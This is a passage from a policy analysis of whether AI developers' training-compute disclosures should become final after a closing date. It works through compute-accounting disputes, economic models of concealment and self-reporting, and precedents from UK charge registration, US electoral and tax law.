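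The test is whether the developer's belief was reasonable when it made the estimate, so missing the margin does not prove that it did anything wrong. A later decision to add 5 trillion tokens, for example, does not make the earlier belief unreasonable. The margin does not raise the threshold, so a developer whose run ends at 1.04 x 10^25 FLOP still has to notify the Commission, even though its estimate was acceptable.

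The Commission gives early estimates as one reason for the 30 percent margin but does not restrict the margin to them, so a developer could also rely on it when reporting a finished run. That is generous for a figure that might become permanent, and a law with a closing date could reasonably require more precision in the final figure than in early estimates. It should also require more than the two significant figures the Commission asks for now. A reported total of 1.0 x 10^25 could mean 9.96 x 10^24 or 1.04 x 10^25, and the EU's presumption of systemic risk applies only to the second.

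### What a developer knows at each stage

Erben and colleagues divide a model's development into six "knowledge points" to decide when a developer can be said to know that the model will cross the threshold.

| Knowledge point | Timing | What the developer knows | Drawback of notifying then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Infrastructure planning | 3 to 12 months before training | Early design ideas, approximate number of parameters, maximum compute available | Very high uncertainty |
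| 2. Architectural design | 1 to 3 months before | Architecture, rough number of parameters, amount of data, preliminary plan | Compute estimate still quite uncertain |
| 3. Scaling experiments (small trial runs) | 2 to 6 weeks before | Tested architecture and training settings | Method may still change |
| 4. Resource commitment | Days to 2 weeks before | Final configuration and committed chips | Regulator has little time to prepare |
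| 5. Training start | Day 0 | First measurements of compute and utilisation | Developer has already committed its resources |
| 6. Training completion | Typically 2 to 6 months after the start | Final compute total | Too late to prevent harm from the run |

They favour notification at the fourth point. By then the developer has finished its trial runs and reserved its chips, so it can make a confident estimate, but it has not yet used most of the compute. Earlier notice would give the regulator more time but a less accurate estimate. They also want the developer to file a fuller report when training ends and another when the model is finished.

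These time spans are informed guesses, since the researchers had little public data and relied partly on informal conversations with company employees. The study is also inconsistent about the fourth point, which the table places days to two weeks before training and the summary places three to four weeks before. Under the EU's two-week rule, a developer that knows 28 days ahead must file at least 14 days before the run starts, while one that knows only three days ahead can file as late as 11 days into the run.

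The fourth point makes sense only if there is a separate training run to commit to. Some developers may instead keep training the same model indefinitely. Suppose a model has used 6.0 x 10^24 FLOP and its developer adds 4.0 x 10^23 every month. The model will reach the threshold in ten months. If the developer has already approved a year of training, it arguably knows this on the first day, but if it approves each month separately, it may not know until shortly before the tenth month. The study suggests starting the clock when a developer commits to a programme that it expects to cross the threshold within a defined period, but does not specify the length of that period.

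In large-scale post-training, such as a long round of reinforcement learning on an existing model, the first four stages can shrink to almost nothing because the developer already has an architecture and may need fewer trial runs. It may also be hard to forecast how much post-training the model will need. Post-training usually takes about 1 percent of compute, but according to the study, the Chinese company DeepSeek used roughly 20 percent of its compute budget for the R1 model on post-training. If the 8.0 x 10^24 FLOP in the running example covered only pre-training, a developer with DeepSeek's split would end at 1.0 x 10^25 FLOP.

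Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, argues that most AI rules depend on large pre-training runs that regulators can see coming. He relies partly on press reports that the gains from larger runs were shrinking, and acknowledges that experts disagreed about this. Whether or not the gains were shrinking, total compute is harder to predict for a filing deadline when developers do more of the work after pre-training.

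### Disputes over what counts

Under the EU's general rule, developers should count all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities, but the Commission's annex makes several exceptions. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) recommends far fewer. It recommends counting all the technical work in a project because developers could otherwise shift compute into exempt activities. The table compares both approaches with the Joint Research Centre study.

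| Activity | European Commission | Erben and colleagues | Casper and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generating private synthetic data | Count, including discarded samples | Exclude data that other models could reuse | Count |
| Training a "teacher" model whose outputs train another model | Exclude | Exclude, but count some uses of the teacher | Count, unless it was a free, open model from someone else |
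| Abandoned training runs | Exclude if only people's lessons carry over | Exclude | Count |
| Training a model to refuse criminal requests | Count | Count | Exclude if it does not improve capabilities |

In reinforcement learning, one of these choices can greatly change the estimate. Suppose the model generates ten answers of equal length for every one it trains on. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter and training on one takes about six, so generating the ten answers takes 20 operations for every six spent on training. A developer that entered only the selected answers in the architecture-based formula would miss more than three-quarters of the compute. The gap was far larger for AlphaGo Zero, which learned the board game Go by playing against itself. According to Erben and colleagues, it used about 540 times as much compute to generate each move as to train on it.

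The compute used to generate those answers would count under both the Commission's annex and the study, because the answers are private data made with the model itself. The annex excludes the compute used to train a separate model that scores the answers. It does not mention the compute used to run the scoring model thousands of times during training, although this should probably count under the general rule.

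Distillation, in which a developer trains a smaller student model on a teacher model's outputs, produces even wider disagreement. Suppose training took 9.0 x 10^24 FLOP for the teacher and 2.0 x 10^24 for the student. The Commission would count the compute used to train the student and to generate any private data for it with the teacher, which could leave the student far below the threshold. Casper and colleagues would add the teacher's training compute, for a total of 1.1 x 10^25 FLOP or more. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, suggest raising the student's count by a factor of up to about ten to reflect the compute that reuse saves, which could put it at 2.0 x 10^25 FLOP.

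If the law ignores the teacher model, developers can build capable models that look cheap to train. Casper and colleagues point to DeepSeek-V3, whose reported cost of less than $6 million left out the teacher that helped to train it. But if the law counts the teacher in full, a company might have to report a weak student as a very large model, and the law would count the same teacher again for every student.

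Abandoned runs complicate the count because a developer may later reuse them. If a developer makes three attempts of 4.0 x 10^24 FLOP each and keeps only the last, the Commission would count 4.0 x 10^24 FLOP, while Casper and colleagues would count 1.2 x 10^25. If an engineer later finds that the second attempt was better at mathematics and merges its parameters into the finished model, the total under the Commission's rules would rise to 8.0 x 10^24, and a report that had already closed would be out of date.

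Combining models can also multiply the total. If a developer joins ten models of 2.0 x 10^24 FLOP each into a mixture of experts, the Commission's rule on combined parameters seems to require adding their compute, for a total of 2.0 x 10^25 FLOP. Erben and colleagues would by default count only the largest model, or 2.0 x 10^24 FLOP, because they doubt that joining models creates many new abilities. They acknowledge that a developer could exploit this rule to hide compute.

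Pistillo and Villalobos would also take into account the compute a model uses to answer questions after release, since using more of it can partly substitute for training. No developer could report that amount accurately before release, because it depends on how people use the model.

### Which facts could close early

The type of chip, the number of chips at the start and the start date could become final soon after training begins, because the developer can read them from its own records and later events cannot change them. Finalizing them at the fourth knowledge point would be too early, since the run could still start a week late or on a smaller cluster. The chip count should be worded as "the run began on 3,000 H100 chips", because "the run used 3,000 H100 chips" would become inaccurate if the developer added 1,000 more in the sixth week.

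The counting method could become final at the same time. The developer would state which formula it used, which activities it included and which version of the rules it followed. It could not then switch to another formula after finding that the other one put the run below the threshold. Casper and colleagues recommend an itemised report that justifies every estimate and exemption, which would describe the method in enough detail to make it final. A final method must still allow for new activities, so a developer that starts using distillation halfway through should have to add an item to the report.

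Informal talks may settle some of these questions first. According to CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*, the Commission's AI Office has relied mainly on technical discussions with companies and expects them to intensify after August 2026. If a closing date fell before those discussions ended, a method could become final while the regulator was still questioning it.

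Total compute should stay open to revision until training ends, and the final figure should refer to a particular version of the model on a particular date. For example, "Version 1 had used 1.1 x 10^25 FLOP by 30 June" remains true if the developer later trains version 2. The model's status would still have to stay open, since more training could take it over the threshold.

In the running example, the original estimate should never have become the final figure for total compute. If the developer filed on the first day and the cluster worked at the expected speed, the extra data would have lengthened the run from 78 days to about 107. The developer would then have known the final total more than ten months before the regulator did. Moving the closing date back would not fix that delay unless the law also required the developer to report the total when the run ended.

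## How a closing date changes the incentive to report truthfully

The developer in the running example knew its final total more than ten months before the regulator did. Whether it would have come forward depends on what it would lose by correcting the report, how likely the regulator was to discover the error, and how large the penalty would then be. A closing date directly lowers the chance that the regulator discovers the error in time. Economists have studied similar choices in crime and arms control since the 1960s.

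### Penalties, detection and confession

In *Crime and Punishment* (1974, first published in 1968), Becker assumes that people commit an offence if they expect to gain more from it than from spending their time and money on something else. For someone indifferent to risk, deterrence depends only on the penalty multiplied by the chance of conviction, so a 10 percent chance of a EUR 100 million fine deters as much as a 50 percent chance of a EUR 20 million fine. Catching offenders costs money, so the cheapest way to deter such people is to catch very few and punish them very heavily.

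By that logic, a legislature could offset an early closing date with larger fines, but AI laws cap their fines, and a larger fine may not be a full substitute. Becker notes that judges commonly believe offenders respond more to the certainty of punishment than to its severity, and data on seven American felonies were consistent with this. In his theory, this means that offenders like taking risks. The felonies included robbery and burglary, though, so the data are weak evidence about companies with lawyers and finance departments.

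*Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (Kaplow and Shavell, 1994) added the option of confessing. In its basic model, people are indifferent to risk, the authority examines some of them at random, and an examination always reveals the truth. Anyone who confesses before being examined pays a smaller penalty and avoids examination. Offenders confess if the smaller penalty is no greater than the full penalty multiplied by the chance of examination. With a full penalty of EUR 100 million and a 30 percent chance of examination, an offender would confess if the smaller penalty were EUR 30 million or less.

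Kaplow and Shavell prove that the authority can always add confession to an existing system and save money without changing how many people offend. It sets the price of confessing equal to the expected penalty for not confessing, and no longer has to examine the people who confess. The result still holds if examinations sometimes fail, but the price has to be lower. If examiners miss a quarter of the violations in the cases they examine, the offender in the example would pay only EUR 22.5 million to confess.

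In the same way, a closing date lowers the most a developer will pay to come forward. If it cuts the chance of examination from 30 percent to 10 percent, that limit falls to EUR 10 million. Because crossing a compute threshold is not an offence, much of the cost of coming forward comes from the duties that follow, such as evaluations and better security. The regulator can waive a fine for late reporting, but it can't waive the duties without defeating the purpose of the threshold.

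In Kaplow and Shavell's model with several kinds of violation, the best policy is to examine most often the people who report no violation. Suppose confessing to the worst violation costs EUR 30 million, and the maximum penalty is EUR 100 million. The authority should examine 30 percent of those who report no violation, 22 percent of those who confess to one that costs EUR 10 million, and none of those who confess to the worst. A compute regulator would therefore direct most of its audits at filings that report no violation, which are also the filings a dishonest developer would most want closed.

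In practice, many people don't confess. Kaplow and Shavell suggest that the discount for confessing may be too small, that people may underestimate the chance of detection or not realise what they have done, and that some know they are unlikely to be caught. An AI developer might break the rule on merged models without knowing it. It also knows far better than the regulator whether someone could detect a false total from its logs.

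These models treat the developer as one person. Han (2015), in *Self-Reporting Schemes and Corporate Crime*, separates the employer from an employee who may benefit from an act that harms the company. An engineer who entered a false figure may keep quiet even if the company would be better off confessing, and with a closing date, that engineer knows how long to wait.

### Games between inspectors and the people they inspect

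A regulator can also adapt to what it expects developers to do. Inspection games are mathematical models of the contest between the two. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) traces these models to arms control analysis in the 1960s and surveys later uses in auditing and environmental surveillance.

In *Applications of Inspection Games*, Avenhaus (2004) derives a condition for a state to comply with an arms treaty. The state complies if the chance that inspectors miss a violation is below 1/(1 + d/b), where d is the state's gain from an undetected violation and b is its loss from a detected one. If the loss is four times the gain, inspections deter violations even when inspectors would miss almost 80 percent of them.

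False alarms make compliance harder to sustain. An inspector that expects the state to comply would rather skip the inspection than risk a false accusation, and then the state has a reason to cheat. Avenhaus shows that the inspector can restore compliance by announcing how strict its tests will be and credibly committing to them. A compute regulator should expect false alarms, since the two standard methods of estimating compute often disagree, so it should publish its audit policy before developers file.

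Avenhaus also applied the theory to ticket inspections on Munich's public transport. In theory, the chance of inspection should equal the fare divided by the fine, and the actual figures roughly matched. The theory also predicts that fines will cover the cost of the inspectors, but in Munich they covered only about half, partly, Avenhaus suggests, because habitual fare dodgers recognised the inspectors in time. AI developers would likewise learn to prepare for a regulator that always audits in the last month before the closing date.

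*Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) analyzes how best to time a limited number of inspections. Suppose a regulator can make one audit in the four quarters before a closing date, and the penalty for a detected violation equals the gain from an undetected one. Under the paper's formula, the regulator should audit in the first quarter with probability 1/5. If the audit is still unused, the probability rises to 1/4 in the second quarter, 1/3 in the third and 1 in the fourth. If the regulator commits to this random schedule in advance, the developer complies for as long as the audit remains unused. After the audit, the developer can cheat without risk for the rest of the year.

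A closing date has the same effect as using up the last inspection. But in this game, an inspector can detect a violation only in the quarter when it happens, whereas a regulator may discover a training run from its logs months after it ended. Another of Avenhaus's models fits better. In it, a thorough inspection at the end of each period finds any violation, and lighter inspections during the period find some of them sooner. If the penalty is greater than the most the inspected party could gain by violating for a full period, it complies even without the lighter inspections. The same result could hold for a closing date, but only if the regulator audited every developer thoroughly just before it.

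*Timely inspection and deterrence* comes closest to modelling a closing date. It concerns treaties with a "critical time", the longest an inspector can take to detect a violation if the treaty is to achieve its aims. In arms control, that time might depend on how long it takes to build a weapon, whereas a legislature would choose the closing date.

### An illustrative model of concealment

The following model is only an illustration, and its numbers are invented. A developer gains B by hiding a training run, mainly because it avoids the cost of the duties. The regulator discovers the truth at a rate of r a year. The report closes after T years. If the regulator discovers the truth before then, the developer pays a penalty F, but later discoveries have no consequences.

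The chance of discovery before the closing date is 1 - e^(-rT), where e is about 2.718. A developer that is indifferent to risk does better by being honest if

(1 - e^(-rT)) x F > B

Avenhaus's condition gives the same inequality if d = B and b = F - B. The table uses r = 0.2, a rate at which the regulator would take an average of five years to discover a hidden run.

| Closing date | Chance of discovery in time | Penalty needed to deter concealment |
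|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 10% | 10.5B |
| 1 year | 18% | 5.5B |
| 2 years | 33% | 3.0B |
| 5 years | 63% | 1.6B |
| 10 years | 86% | 1.2B |
| None | 100% eventually | Just over B |

With a one-year closing date, an EU fine of EUR 300 million would deter concealment worth up to about EUR 54 million, compared with about EUR 190 million with a five-year date. California's maximum fine of $1 million would deter concealment worth only about $180,000 with a one-year date. The real penalty may be larger because customers might leave after a scandal, even after the closing date.

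The result depends only on r multiplied by T. A regulator that shortened the closing date from five years to one would have to discover hidden runs five times as fast to deter them equally well. A deadline may make officials work faster, but probably not five times faster without better technical detection methods. The rate r is also constant in the model, but in practice it probably falls as evidence disappears.

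Finality can also increase B. Suppose avoiding the duties saves a developer EUR 20 million a year for the three years its model is on sale. The developer expects to save about EUR 45 million if the regulator can end the exemption whenever it learns the truth, and about EUR 51 million if the exemption becomes permanent after one year.

There is still a case for an eventual closing date. Listokin (2002), in *Efficient Time Bars*, argues that potential criminals care less about the future than society does, so punishing them after a long delay deters little and may cost a lot. If a developer discounts future penalties at 10 percent a year, the penalty needed is 5.8B with a one-year date, 1.9B with a five-year date and 1.5B with a 20-year date. Extending the date from one year to five therefore lowers the required penalty much more than extending it from five to 20.

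A legislature could also allow penalties after the closing date. It might make the developer's exemption final after one year but allow fines for concealment for ten. If B stayed the same, the penalty needed to deter concealment would fall from 5.5B to 1.2B. The developer would keep an undeserved exemption, but it would have had much less reason to lie.

### Mistakes that a developer finds later

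Suppose the developer filed in good faith and later finds that its figure was too low. Let K be the cost of correcting it, including the new duties, any fine for the late report and any investigation. If t years have passed since filing, the expected penalty for staying silent is (1 - e^(-r(T - t))) x F. A developer that cares only about money will correct the report if K is lower than this expected penalty.

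With a penalty of EUR 100 million, r = 0.2 and a five-year closing date, the expected penalty for silence is EUR 63 million on the day of filing. It falls to EUR 33 million after three years, EUR 18 million after four, and less than EUR 2 million in the last month. If a correction costs EUR 20 million, the developer will correct only the errors it finds in roughly the first three years and ten months. With a one-year closing date, it will never correct any, because the expected penalty starts at only EUR 18 million. If the report never closed, the expected penalty would stay at EUR 100 million however late the developer found the error.

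Some companies would correct their reports anyway, because the people in charge think it is right or because they expect a former employee to reveal the error. But a closing date also discourages developers from looking for errors. A company that recalculates its old totals in the fourth year may have to choose between making an expensive correction and deliberately staying silent, and it can avoid that choice by not recalculating.

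### Encouraging corrections near the closing date

Under a fraud exception, the regulator has to prove that a false report was deliberate. If it could prove this in half the cases it discovered after the closing date, the penalty needed with a one-year closing date would fall from 5.5B to about 1.7B. If it could prove this in only one case in five, the penalty would fall to 2.9B.

An exception to the closing date for false reports may do nothing about honest mistakes. If it covers only reports that the developer knew were false when it filed them, a developer that finds an error later can wait for the closing date and avoid a penalty. If it also covers deliberate silence about errors found later, the expected penalty no longer falls to zero, but the developer then has a reason to discourage its engineers from writing down what they find, since those records could show that it knew.

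A continuing duty to correct would make the silence itself a breach. If the regulator had five years from the day the developer found the error to penalise that silence, the expected penalty would be EUR 63 million even for an error found a week before the closing date. The regulator would need evidence of when the developer found the error, probably from internal messages. The duty would also have to end at some point, because there is little point in requiring a correction that nobody may act on. A legislature could limit the duty to errors the developer finds before the closing date, but still allow fines after that date for silence about them.

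A cheap correction period lowers K instead. If the cost of correcting fell from EUR 20 million to EUR 2 million, the developer would correct any error it found more than about five weeks before the closing date. The regulator can't always reduce the cost that far. If EUR 15 million of the original EUR 20 million pays for evaluations and security, the cost can't fall below EUR 15 million. With a one-year date, the developer would then correct only errors it found in the first 68 days. The developer in the running example learned its final total on about day 107, so it would not correct its report.

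Reduced penalties for corrections could also help dishonest developers, who might file a low figure and correct it only if an audit began. For a similar problem with criminal confessions, Kaplow and Shavell recommend a large discount when the police have little evidence and a small one when the police already have a lot. A compute rule could likewise withdraw the discount once the regulator opened an inquiry.

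### Vague filings, late corrections and early objections

A developer that can't correct its figure later has a reason to file one that is hard to prove wrong, such as "between 7 x 10^24 and 1.2 x 10^25 FLOP". It may also attach thousands of pages of logs so that nobody can accuse it of leaving anything out. Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) warn in *From Principles to Rules* that specific rules can encourage box-ticking, and they assume that AI regulators have limited expertise and access to information. A regulator with few engineers might not find the important page before the report closes. The law could make only the figures in a required field final and leave everything in the attachments open.

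Excessive filings can cancel the savings from self-reporting. Suppose an examination costs EUR 500,000, the regulator would otherwise examine 20 percent of developers, and it spends EUR 50,000 processing each case. By Kaplow and Shavell's formula for administrative costs, the regulator saves EUR 60,000 on each developer that self-reports. If protective attachments raise the processing cost to EUR 200,000, the regulator instead loses EUR 60,000 on each one.

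One-sided finality can also make developers overstate their compute. A company that expects to use 9 x 10^24 FLOP may report 1.1 x 10^25, because it can't raise its figure later but the regulator can still punish it for reporting too little. The company then carries out evaluations that the law doesn't require, and the regulator spends time on a model that is below the threshold.

In the model above, developers have no reason to delay a correction they intend to make, since each month of silence adds to the risk of a penalty. In practice, they may benefit from waiting if the closing date also binds the regulator, because a correction on the last day leaves no time for follow-up questions. A rule could remove this advantage by keeping any corrected figure open to review for another six months.

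A closing date can also leave the regulator too little time to review a report. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for approving frontier AI models before release, describes how a 1938 law gave the US Food and Drug Administration only 60 days to refuse an unsafe drug. Amendments in 1962 extended this to 180 days. A compute regulator that runs out of time must either let a report close without understanding it or object just in case. If it objects to every report, no report closes and honest developers get no certainty. The law could require reasons for each objection, but that would favour developers whose filings are the hardest to understand. Pausing the clock while the regulator waits for answers seems better, because the developer then gains nothing by replying slowly.

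### Evidence from real time limits

There is little evidence of how large these effects are in practice. Baker and Miceli (2000), in *Statutes of limitations for accident cases*, examine a similar trade-off in personal injury and property damage claims. A shorter time limit gives people less reason to be careful, but it reduces court errors caused by stale evidence and saves legal costs. Baker and Miceli tested their theory on the time limits of 47 American states in 1916, using 1910 census data, and found that it explained the differences between states reasonably well.

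Their results concern how long legislatures made the time limits, and do not show whether people took less care or told fewer lies under any particular limit. No natural or laboratory experiment seems to measure how a closing date affects voluntary corrections, although research on tax or environmental enforcement may contain one. Such an experiment would have to check reports against audits as well as count corrections, since corrections could fall either because people made fewer mistakes or because they left more of them uncorrected.

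### The running example under the four designs

Suppose the closing date, if there is one, falls 12 months after filing. The developer made an honest estimate but did not correct its report after learning, around day 107, that the run had crossed the threshold. The regulator learns this in month 14. The last column of the table applies the illustrative model to a developer that deliberately conceals a run.

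| Design | Who may reopen the report in month 14 | What the developer owes | What the regulator loses | Penalty needed to deter concealment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revisable filing | Developer and regulator | The duties for a model above the threshold, and possibly a fine | Oversight during the months before it learned the total | Just over B |
| One-sided finality | Regulator | The duties, and possibly a fine | Oversight during those months, and any corrections the developer would have made after month 12 | Just over B |
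| Finality with a fraud exception | Regulator, if it can prove deliberate falsehood or omission | Nothing, unless the regulator proves its case | Oversight of the model, if it cannot prove intent | About 1.7B, if it can prove half the cases |
| Conclusive certificate | Nobody | Nothing | Oversight of the model, and the chance to prove the true total in court | About 5.5B, if fines also end at the closing date |

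With a revisable filing, the developer faces the full expected penalty from day 107 onwards, so it has a strong reason to report the new total. But it can never be certain that its report is final, because the regulator could reopen it in year six over a disagreement about which compute to count.

One-sided finality gives the developer at least as strong a reason to correct the figure between day 107 and month 12. After that, the regulator can still discover the error, but the developer can no longer earn leniency by correcting it. A developer that first notices its mistake in month 13 can only wait for the regulator to find out, unless the law lets it warn the regulator without changing the report.

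If the report closes to both sides with an exception for fraud, and that exception does not cover silence, the expected penalty for silence on day 107 is only about 13 percent of F. The report stands because the estimate was honest on the day of filing. If the exception does cover silence, the regulator has a reasonable case, because the developer's own records show how much data it used for training and it could hardly claim not to know the size of its largest run. The developer could still claim that nobody compared the final total with the figure in the report. The regulator might then have to designate the model based on its capabilities instead.

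A public authority would presumably make some checks before issuing a conclusive certificate. If it examined the logs after the run ended, it would find that the run had used 1.1 x 10^25 FLOP and refuse to certify that the model was below the threshold. If it relied on the original estimate, it would issue the certificate, and someone who later claimed that the model had injured them could not argue in court that the model had crossed the threshold.

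## What company, election, tax and merger law show about closed filings

English courts have dealt with mistaken conclusive certificates since the early twentieth century, mostly in disputes between lenders and liquidators. American election law, American tax law and European merger law also close official questions after a set date, each with different exceptions. The cases show who benefits when a filing closes, who bears the loss from mistakes left in it, and what happens to someone who lies and later tells the truth.

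### Company charges and the registrar's certificate

A charge, such as a mortgage on a factory, gives a lender the right to recover its money from particular assets if a company fails to repay a loan. Suppliers and other lenders can't tell by looking at a factory that it is mortgaged, so under UK law the company or the lender is expected to register the charge at Companies House, the public company registry. Section 859A of the Companies Act 2006 allows 21 days, counted from the day after the company creates the charge.

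Missing the deadline mainly hurts the lender. Section 859H makes the charge void against a liquidator, an administrator and the company's other creditors, so the lender can still claim its money but loses its priority. Suppose a failed company has £1 million left and owes £800,000 to a bank and £600,000 to its suppliers. If the bank has a valid charge over everything, it recovers the full £800,000 and the suppliers share £200,000, or about 33 pence in the pound. If the charge is void, everyone gets about 71 pence in the pound, and the suppliers are about £229,000 better off. (This leaves out insolvency costs and debts that the law ranks separately.)

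After registering a charge, the registrar issues a certificate. Until 2013, the law treated the certificate as conclusive evidence that the lender had met all the registration requirements. The Court of Appeal tested that rule in *Re C L Nye* (1971), and recounted the facts of that case in *Exeter Trust Ltd v Screenways Ltd* (1991). The company had created a charge by 9 March 1964, but the papers gave the date as 18 June. The lender delivered them on 3 July, 15 days after the false date and nearly four months after the real one. The company went into liquidation 13 days later.

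The liquidators asked the court to declare the charge void. The first judge agreed, because the lender would otherwise benefit from its own wrong, but the Court of Appeal reversed the decision. Lord Justice Harman reasoned that the register exists to protect people who rely on the certificate, and that they would have no such protection if a court could question the certificate whenever someone found a mistake.

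In *R v Registrar of Companies, ex parte Central Bank of India* (1986), the registrar accepted a charge although copies of the documents had arrived late. A judge quashed his decision, but the Court of Appeal disagreed. The High Court's *Trevor Binyon & Anor v Suzerain Investment Holdings Limited & Ors* (2024), which cites the case under the borrower's name, Esal (Commodities), explains that the registrar had been wrong to find that the lender had met the requirements, but once he had issued the certificate, nobody could bring evidence to prove his mistake.

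Lord Justice Slade pointed out in the 1986 case that a certificate protects a charge only against the objection that it was not properly registered, so a charge that is invalid for another reason stays invalid. He also declined to decide what would happen if the certificate contained an obvious error or if someone had obtained it by fraud. A legislature that borrowed the English wording for training runs would therefore leave the question of fraud unresolved.

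Later judges applied the rule even when everyone agreed that something had gone wrong. In Exeter Trust's case, the lender missed the deadline by oversight and obtained a court order for more time. It delivered its papers at 10:10 a.m. on a day in December 1988, and the company went into liquidation at a meeting that began at 11:30. Another judge later cancelled the order for more time. Lord Justice Nourse wrote that principle and earlier cases both suggested the certificate was still conclusive. In *Ali v Top Marques Car Rental Ltd and Others* (2006), a judge had delayed a late registration by 14 days so that creditors could object, but Companies House mistakenly issued the certificate at once. The court held that it could no longer intervene.

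### Who benefits from the certificate

Lenders and the people who later buy property from them benefit most. In *Registration of Charges Created by Companies and Limited Liability Partnerships* (2010), the Department for Business, Innovation and Skills (BIS) explained that the Land Registry relied on the certificate when it guaranteed a lender's power to sell mortgaged land. Without a certificate, the Land Registry put a warning on the land register, and buyers had to investigate the charge themselves. In January 2010, only 3,219 of the 847,549 company charges on the register had such a warning.

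Other creditors bear the consequences of the error. In *Nye*, they had no part in preparing the papers, yet the lender that delivered the false date kept its priority. BIS recognised that third parties might suffer when a certificate kept a late charge valid, and asked whether this happened in practice. It had figures only for the late filings that the registrar caught. In the ten months to January 2010, he accepted 124,373 charges and rejected 2,168 for lateness. After a rejection, the lender and the company usually created a new charge, which is easy as long as the company is solvent and willing.

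To issue the certificate, officials also had to check that a short summary of the charge was accurate, which BIS said might take legal judgement beyond their capability. The Law Commission, which recommends law reforms for England and Wales, had proposed that Companies House stop checking the summaries and stop issuing conclusive certificates.

The government kept the certificate but narrowed what it proves. The reform took effect in April 2013, according to the Law Commission's *Company Security Interests*. Under section 859I, the certificate now proves only that the required documents reached the registrar in time. If there is a written charge, those documents must include a certified copy of it, so a reader can check the charge itself as well as the summary. The 21-day limit remained, and it works partly because lenders have a strong reason to meet it. The UK government's *Registration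 of Company Charges* (2011) notes that lenders or their representatives almost always do the filing.

The 2024 case shows that a certificate may still fail if it describes the wrong thing. VE Global gave some investors a charge in December 2021, but nobody registered it. In January 2022 the company signed an amendment that added another investor, and Companies House received the amendment without the original document. The registrar then certified a charge dated 18 January 2022. The High Court found that no such charge existed, because the amendment had only extended the December one. The certificate could not protect the December charge, because the registrar had never received the document that created it, and the investors lost their priority against the company's administrators.

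Under Ireland's *Companies Act 2014*, a certificate is conclusive except for any property that the filing left out. If a lender takes a charge over three buildings but lists only two, the certificate doesn't protect its claim to the third. The older English approach might have protected it. In a 1924 case, a filing mentioned a lease but omitted the movable goods that the company had also charged, and the court held that the certificate covered both. McGrath (2013) argues that Irish judges misread the country's earlier rule and undermined the purpose of the register.

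A closed filing can also harm the filer. In the High Court's *Igroup Ltd. v Ocwen (An UnLtd. Company) & Ors* (2003), a mortgage lender asked to withdraw schedules that its group's solicitors had attached to registration forms. The schedules contained customers' names, loan balances and monthly payments, none of which the forms required. The judge refused because he could correct errors in the register's own entries but not the forms that people had submitted, and because the information was accurate, which left no misstatement to correct. An AI developer that attached details of its model's architecture to a compute report would want the right to withdraw them, even if the compute figure was final.

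### The deadline for presidential electors

In American presidential elections, voters in each state choose electors, who meet in December to vote for the president. Congress counts their votes in January. After the disputed election of 1876, Congress passed the Electoral Count Act of 1887 to help decide between rival groups of electors from the same state. Under a rule lawyers call the safe harbour, if a state settled its disputes at least six days before the electors met, using laws it had passed before election day, Congress had to treat the result as conclusive. A state that missed the date could still appoint electors, but it lost the guarantee that Congress would accept them.

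In 2000, Florida certified that George W. Bush had beaten Al Gore by 537 votes out of nearly six million. On 8 December the state's highest court ordered a hand recount of ballots on which machines had found no vote for president. The US Supreme Court halted the count the next day and ruled in *Bush v. Gore* on 12 December. Seven justices found constitutional problems with the recount, mainly because counties were using different standards to judge the ballots. Five of them concluded that it was too late to start again because Florida's legislature had meant to use the safe harbour, which expired that day.

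The dissenters replied that the date was optional. Justice Stevens pointed to the 1960 election, when Hawaii first certified electors for Richard Nixon and then, after a recount, for John F. Kennedy. Congress accepted the Kennedy electors, although the state had appointed them on 4 January 1961, weeks after the statutory deadlines. Whichever side was right about Florida law, the Court used a date meant to protect finished counts as a reason to stop an unfinished one. Its own order had also used up three of the last four days before that date. A closing date for training-run disclosures could also stop an audit that had already begun, unless the law suspended the deadline.

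Congress rewrote the rules in the Electoral Count Reform Act of 2022, after the attempts to overturn the 2020 result. Section 5 of title 3 of the United States Code now requires each state's governor, or another executive named in state law, to certify the electors at least six days before they meet. Congress must treat the certificate as conclusive. But if a state or federal court orders a new or revised certificate before the day the electors meet, it replaces the old one. Presidential candidates can take federal claims to a special panel of three judges, with a fast appeal to the Supreme Court.

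In the 2024 presidential election, states had to certify their electors by 11 December and the electors met on 17 December, so the certificate's filing deadline and closing date were six days apart. This short interval can work because officials and party observers have already watched the count for weeks, the ballots still exist, and the losing candidate has a strong reason to look for errors. States also can't wait for a better answer, because a president's term ends on 20 January. No comparable event would stop a regulator from taking another three months to check a training run.

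### How long the American tax authorities have

Tax law comes closer to compute reporting, because taxpayers calculate their own figures and the authorities examine only some returns. Section 6501 of the Internal Revenue Code gives the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) three years from the filing of a return to assess more tax. The period is six years if the taxpayer leaves out income worth more than 25 percent of the income stated in the return. There is no limit if the taxpayer files a fraudulent return to evade tax or files no return. A taxpayer who paid too much generally has three years from filing or two years from payment, whichever is later, to claim a refund.

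These periods depend partly on how hard the error is to find. In the US Supreme Court's *Badaracco et al. v. Commissioner of Internal Revenue* (1984), Justice Stevens quoted an earlier ruling that explained why large omissions get extra time. An official can spot a mistake in an item reported on a tax return, but the return contains no clue to an item the taxpayer left out. The same is true of compute disclosures. Suppose a developer correctly reports a model with 100 billion parameters and 18.3 trillion training tokens but gives a total of 8.0 x 10^24 FLOP. An official can find the error by multiplying the parameters, the tokens and the standard factor of six, which gives 1.1 x 10^25. If the developer had instead left 5 trillion tokens out of the reported count, the figures would agree with the total and the official would see no error.

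In *Badaracco*, the Court had to decide whether filing an honest amended return after a false one could bring back the three-year limit. Ernest Badaracco and his son were partners in an electrical contracting business and filed false returns for 1965 to 1969. Grand juries demanded the business's records in 1970 and 1971. In August 1971 the two men filed honest amended returns and paid the missing tax. Each later pleaded guilty to a charge concerning the 1967 returns. In November 1977, more than six years after the amended returns, the IRS demanded a fraud penalty of 50 percent of the tax they had originally left unpaid. The Badaraccos argued that the IRS had missed the three-year limit.

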